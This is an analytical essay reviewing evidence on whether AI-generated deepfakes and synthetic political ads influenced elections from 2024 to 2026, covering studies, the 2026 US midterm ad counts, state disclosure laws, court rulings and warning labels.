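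Such counts measure only exposure to the most successful items. They cannot rule out an effect on votes too small or scattered to notice. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reports that CETaS wants the law to require social media platforms to give access to data on disinformation campaigns. Without such data, outsiders can seldom tell who saw a fake, let alone what they did afterwards. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) notes that AI tools had evolved rapidly since the 2024 votes, so the threat has changed since the period these low counts cover.

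In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database from 2024 elections around the world. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

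For each deceptive item, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed deepfake was a video with a hired actor. They also collected evidence that cruder methods were more common. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made without AI, as AI fakes in the US election. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a genuine video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, reversing a prediction he had made.

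The cost estimates are convincing for the Biden call, since $150 might also have hired an impressionist, but less so for Slovakia, where a forger would have needed someone who could imitate a newspaper journalist. Because they cover single items, the estimates also leave out how much easier AI makes it to produce hundreds in many languages. The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, so its even split between deceptive and harmless uses may not hold for unreported fakes.

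### Is demand the limit?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that producing more misinformation does little to increase its influence, which is limited by demand. AI lowers the cost of producing a fake but not the cost of reaching an audience. People look for claims that fit their worldview and are less sceptical of them. Committed partisans already have more such material than they can read, so new fakes compete for the same people's attention. People who dislike the message are hard to convince, however realistic the fake is.

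The events of 2024 mostly fit this account. Two of the largest false stories of the US campaign, that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal government had mishandled hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact. But *Generative Propaganda* suggests that fear of lawsuits and embarrassment also holds creators back. If so, deception could grow where they can stay anonymous or work from abroad, even if demand does not change.

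Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well. De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that it applies to countries like Slovakia, where low trust in the news leads people to seek alternative sources and politicians themselves spread fakes. They point out that researchers cannot see much of what circulates on encrypted apps. In Kőváry Sólymos' investigation, a search of Facebook's public pages, public groups and verified profiles found only 20 posts about the Šimečka clip. The count was low because the clip had spread mainly through personal accounts, which the search tool did not cover. The trail on Telegram ended at a private account. The Brennan Center notes that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became apparent only years later.

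The evidence also covers local races poorly. A fake about a council candidate might need to move only a few hundred votes to change the result, in a town with no reporter to expose it or enter it in a database. General trust could also decline slowly over many elections, without any incident that a researcher could count.

These objections mean that the counts are a minimum estimate of exposure to deepfakes, but they don't show that deepfakes changed votes. The claim that a deepfake decided a national election in 2023 or 2024 remains unsupported. An effect on a small local race is more plausible, but hardly anyone has looked for one.

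### What experiments add

Experiments can measure belief directly, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, recruited 5,750 Americans for two experiments with simulated news feeds. In the first, participants were shown an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but audio and text deceived people at similar rates. In the second, participants tried to tell deepfakes from real clips. Party loyalty strongly affected their accuracy on the real clips but not on the deepfakes, which suggests that partisans dismissed genuine footage they disliked.

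That result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI video adds little to older forms of deception. But the researchers ran the experiments in 2020, with the deepfakes of that time, and measured belief immediately after a single exposure. It is also hardly reassuring that almost half of viewers believed a false scandal.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain by dismissing true stories as fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals, and some then read an invented response from the politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, a false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When participants saw video of the scandal, the same claim had little effect. The claim did not lower general trust in the media in either case.

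So Chesney and Citron were right that the dividend exists, but in these experiments video evidence was still strong enough to overcome a denial. That advantage depends on viewers thinking video is hard to fake, and the experiments predate today's generators. They also measured support for a politician in a survey rather than actual votes, though support is closer to vote choice than belief is.

The strongest evidence that synthetic media can change political opinions comes from text that involves no forgery. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations moved opinions between 40% and just over 50% more than a short written message from the same model did. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better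 instructions increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Combining the most effective methods shifted opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot can therefore mislead voters without impersonating anyone, and provenance records or labels would not correct its errors. But the participants were paid to talk to the models, and they gave opinions on issues rather than voting. Reaching an audience would be difficult here too, because a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

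*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) provides some evidence about general trust outside the laboratory. It examined popular comments on X about recordings that people had presented as genuine or dismissed as fake during Sudan's civil war. One post carried an AI-generated recording of the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appearing to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust, but suspicion of AI made up only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified. Far more commenters attacked the person who had posted the recording. The 82% is not the share who recognised the fake, because Mohamed also counted as distrustful some commenters who accepted the recording and defended al-Burhan's orders but rejected the caption.

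In the other case, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 2% accepted his claim and 91% rejected it. That agrees with the American finding that denials work poorly against recordings, though many commenters already disliked Ardol.

Comments are a weak measure of belief. People who write them are likely to be more political than those who only read. Mohamed also selected the most-liked comments on a single platform, excluded those with profanity, and had to infer what the writers believed. In a separate survey, the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports asked people directly about the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti. The army's supporters had declared him dead and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated. Of 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of him, 47% either disbelieved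 the video or were unsure about it. The results do not separate those who suspected AI from those who believed in a body double, another popular theory, or who wanted him dead.

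## Synthetic campaign advertising, disclosure laws and public resilience, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has identified the maker of the Slovak recording, and the consultant behind the Biden robocall used a false caller ID to conceal its source. By autumn 2026, the most prominent political deepfakes in the United States were advertisements whose sponsors defended them when challenged. Exposing a deepfake is less useful when its maker already admits that the scene never happened.

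### Canada and Ireland in 2025

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) measured how common synthetic images were around Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025 and how many people saw them. The researchers collected 187,778 image posts about the election from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They ran the images through a detector trained on more than five million examples, then used AI models to sort the flagged posts by apparent message and the people who posted them by political leaning.

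The detector flagged 5.9% of the images, from 2.2% on Bluesky to 7.9% on X. In the paper, "deepfake" covers all of these, including memes, artwork and simple logo edits, and about half were benign or had nothing to do with politics. Right-leaning accounts had a higher rate (9.2%) than left-leaning ones (3.9%). Flagged images received 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones 0.1%. On average, a flagged image on X therefore got roughly a seventeenth as many views as an unflagged one.

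In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the detector correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of synthetic ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 6.6% of its images were synthetic, and about 13% of those flagged as synthetic were real. On Bluesky, where synthetic images were rarer, more than a third of the flagged images would be real. The overall figure is therefore more reliable than the comparison between platforms.

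The low share of views is good evidence that synthetic images did not dominate these platforms. But the study did not cover video, audio, Facebook or private messages. It also found that realistic fabricated images, though less common, drew more views than most other political categories, so an average over thousands of memes is a poor measure of the danger of one well-made fake.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook video imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Synthetic versions of its journalists reported that Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent leading the polls, had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed the false report. Connolly told voters that she was still a candidate, and Meta removed the video. She won with 63% of first-preference votes.

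The Irish video was a traditional hoax that worked only on people who thought it was real. It was unusually easy to refute, because a candidate can prove that she is still running by saying so. If the video had accused her of taking a bribe, her denial would have been much harder to verify in the time left. She won by a landslide, so the video is very unlikely to have threatened the result, though the margin does not show how many of her supporters believed it.

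### Counting the midterm ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, began counting AI-made ads during the 2026 midterm campaign. It published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated it in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported the October figures.

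| Count published or running to | Ads | Spending | Ads from Republican side | Ads from Democratic side | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 campaign. By October 2026, Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the money.

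The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers and having their own coders look for synthetic visuals. They used estimates of each ad's cost from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. The $137 million total is an undercount, since coders can easily miss a synthetic handshake or street scene. It also includes ads that used AI in any way, not just deepfakes of opponents.

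Some of the growth may come from how the researchers searched. In May their coders had only just started, so the count depended more on news reports and disclaimers, and ads without a disclaimer were harder to find than in October. The rise in unlabelled ads from 52% to 73% therefore doesn't prove that campaigns became less open. The growth in spending is too large for the search method to explain, and 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the beginning of April.

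A higher figure, $187 million, appeared after the election. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, takes it from an article by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute, and adds that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck also reports a more than 3,000-fold increase from 2024, which is consistent with Wesleyan's figure for that year. But Deck does not explain how the total was calculated, so the increase from $137 million to $187 million may reflect both new spending and a different way of counting.

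Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their voters viewed it more favourably. In a survey that Greenwood describes, more Republican than Democratic political consultants said they used AI every day. In another survey, however, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

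### The ads against James Talarico

James Talarico, a Democratic state representative running for the US Senate in Texas, was a target from the spring onwards. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which a synthetic Talarico stood smiling before a Texas flag and read out genuine old social media posts by the candidate. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the figure pausing over one post to say, "So true. So true." The ad carried an "AI-generated" label.

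In June the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico. In one, PolitiFact reports, he appears as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary", while a woman hurries three children past. Talarico used that phrase in a 2021 Texas House debate, but the street scene, including the preacher's speech about Jesus as "a radical feminist", never took place.

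By early September, the campaign of his opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, had released its own ad. In it, a synthetic Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon and recites a new version of Genesis in which God creates six genders. Talarico replied that the makers were "lying about a candidate in this race" and said he had tried as a legislator to ban such videos (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*).

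Few viewers could have taken the crayon scene for hidden-camera footage, but they might more easily have believed that Talarico had said the words, because the ads mixed his real statements with invented ones in the same lifelike voice. A voter who had heard that he once called God nonbinary could not easily tell where the real quotation ended. Sponsors elsewhere defended such ads by saying that they drew on real statements. When the group Front Line Action showed the Michigan candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card, it said that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in records about his associates.

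### Did the ads change votes?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, as the law firm WilmerHale recorded in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Republicans had paid for most of the AI ads, but their defeat does not by itself show that the ads failed. Amos (2026) raised the question of the ads' effectiveness soon after the vote in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, and mentioned Steve Hilton, who had appeared as an AI-made gladiator and lost the race for governor of California.

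A candidate's win or loss cannot show whether AI ads against her changed votes. If she would have won 54% of the vote without the ads, and they reduced her share by two points, she still wins with 52% and the ads look like a failure. Sponsors also spend most on attacking candidates who have a real chance, so the targets of AI ads will often win even if every ad does some damage.

Campaigns and outside groups spent so much on advertising in the Texas race that nobody could isolate the effect of the synthetic crayon and Bible imagery on the final count. Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on advertising between the May runoff and early September, while groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million before a fund associated with President Trump added $10 million, according to Fortune (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that advertisers then spent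 more than $112 million on the race from 8 to 27 September, with outside groups paying for 82.5% of it.

Experiments on political ads in general give better support for the sceptical view. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. On average, the ads barely changed how people rated the candidates or intended to vote. An AI ad would have to be much more persuasive than an ordinary one to have a large effect.

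The little evidence on that comparison suggests the opposite, though it comes from consumer brands. Researchers at Syracuse University and the polling firm Ipsos showed 3,000 Americans ten human-made ads and ten AI-made ones. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that the AI ads scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness, even though only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence. But the study did not test the feature that makes political deepfakes worrying, which is that they can show a rival saying something they never said.

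In a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret. People can report only the deceptions they later discovered, so it leaves out anyone who is still fooled. It may also include people who were fooled for a few seconds by a harmless background. Because it measures belief, it doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

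Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share the ads had become as important as changing minds, so some sponsors may not have been trying to persuade anyone directly. News coverage of the Bible ad repeated its accusation to people who had never seen it, at no cost to Paxton. Ridout also worried that candidates would spend their time correcting fabrications instead of explaining their plans, and that voters would stop believing anything.

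Large effects on votes therefore seem unlikely, and small ones are untested. Brookings made a similar point about 2024, when commentators moved quickly from predicting disaster to declaring that nothing had happened, with too little data to support either claim. A useful test would randomly assign voters to see an AI version of an attack ad, the same attack with an actor or a narrator, or no ad. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the synthetic likeness adds to the attack's effect.

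### State laws and the free-speech rulings

In October 2026, Solender counted four American states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. No federal law specifically regulates AI-made political ads. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules, and said that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applied regardless of the technology used. That ban does not cover an ad like Paxton's, which openly came from an opponent. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads, so television stations have little freedom to reject them.

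Disclosure rules vary by state. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the usual requirement as a clear written or spoken label. Georgia has no such rule, so a Republican group could legally run unlabelled deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff there. Texas has had a criminal ban since 2019, but it covers only videos made with intent to deceive and published within 30 days of an election. Paxton's ad came out about eight weeks before the vote, outside that window, and his lawyers could also have called it satire.

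California went further but lost in court. In 2024 it passed two laws after Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a parody in which Kamala Harris's cloned voice said she was a "diversity hire". The first, AB 2839, allowed people to sue over materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label in text as large as the largest on the screen, which Kohls said would leave no room for his video. The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label materially deceptive election content.

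A federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both California laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it restricted speech according to its content and was much broader than necessary. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Because the second ruling rested on Section 230 rather than free speech, a state could not fix the problem by defining deepfakes more narrowly. The judgments barred California from enforcing either law, but a trial court's decision does not bind courts in other states.

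There is a serious free-speech case against banning deceptive political content. Political speech receives the strongest protection in American law, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to remove that protection. A ban requires officials or judges to decide which attacks on politicians are acceptable, often weeks before those politicians are up for election. People may also delete jokes to avoid lawsuits they would win. Politicians who are targeted can respond, as Talarico did, with a large audience and a campaign budget.

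Those who want to protect voters can reply that a rebuttal works only if it reaches the people who saw the fake before they vote. Defamation suits take years, and a politician has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Unlike harsh opinion, a fabricated quotation gives voters false evidence about what a candidate said, and they have an interest in hearing candidates' real words before choosing. Disclosure rules do not ban speech, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political ads to name their sponsors.

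The two sides disagree most about deepfakes that attack a politician's views, where satire and deception look alike, and less about fakes that concern the vote itself. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A narrow law of that kind would cover a fake announcement that polling stations had closed, and perhaps the Biden robocall. For the Talarico ads, many American courts are likely to allow a labelling requirement at most.

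### Whether warnings and labels work

A deepfake may influence viewers even when it is labelled as synthetic. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. All then answered questions about the person's guilt.

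Most participants relied on the confession in the video even after an explicit warning that it was fake. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning and knew that the video was fake. The result casts doubt on the assumption behind disclosure laws that viewers will disregard a video if they know it is fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a milder explanation for their results, which is that the way they framed the task may have led people to use the video. Someone who must answer questions about a stranger after seeing a single video about them has little else to go on. Voters usually know more about a Senate candidate, and party loyalty would limit how far one clip could move them. It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on AI, since cartoons and impressionists can also influence what people think of someone, even though viewers know they aren't seeing a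 recording of that person.

Labels can also change how viewers see an ad's sponsor. The researcher Scott Brennen told Marketplace (2024) about a 2024 experiment on AI labels in political ads. Viewers who saw a label thought less of the candidate who had used AI if that candidate belonged to their own party or to no party. The effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label. Participants gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the approach most states had chosen.

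These experiments suggest that a prominent label is worth having but will not undo the damage from an attack. A label might discourage some campaigns from using deepfakes if their own supporters punish them for it. That risk did not prevent the El-Sayed ad, which carried both a written and a spoken disclosure.

### Preparing institutions for the next fake

If labelled synthetic ads still have some influence on voters, much depends on whether voters can quickly get a trusted account of what happened. In January 2026 Demos and CETaS published Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, the successor to the 2020 workshops. It focuses on a country's ability to keep people informed and coordinated during a crisis. It works through four scenarios instead of six and groups its proposals into seven areas of intervention.

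Like the 2020 exercise, it cannot show which remedy would do the most good. For that, institutions have to try the remedies.

Canada has tried one of the most developed procedures for warning the public about election interference. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, in place since 2019, a panel of five senior civil servants decides during a campaign whether to make an announcement. They do so if an incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. The panel consists of officials rather than ministers, so the governing party does not decide whether to publicly correct a damaging fake.

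The panel made no such announcement in the elections of 2019, 2021 or 2025. Nothing serious enough may have occurred, or the threshold may be too high for fakes that spread within hours. In 2025 a separate government task force held regular briefings and disclosed smaller incidents, including a campaign on the Chinese app WeChat about the Liberal leader Mark Carney. The task force informed voters this way without declaring the whole election in danger. No one has measured whether the briefings made voters better at recognising false claims or just more suspicious.

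Five officials also need time to gather evidence and agree, while a fake like the Connolly bulletin needs correcting within hours. The candidate and the broadcaster could each refute that video from their own knowledge, and an election authority could confirm that her name was still on the ballot. A protocol is more useful for a recording like the one in Slovakia, where only the people accused have direct knowledge.
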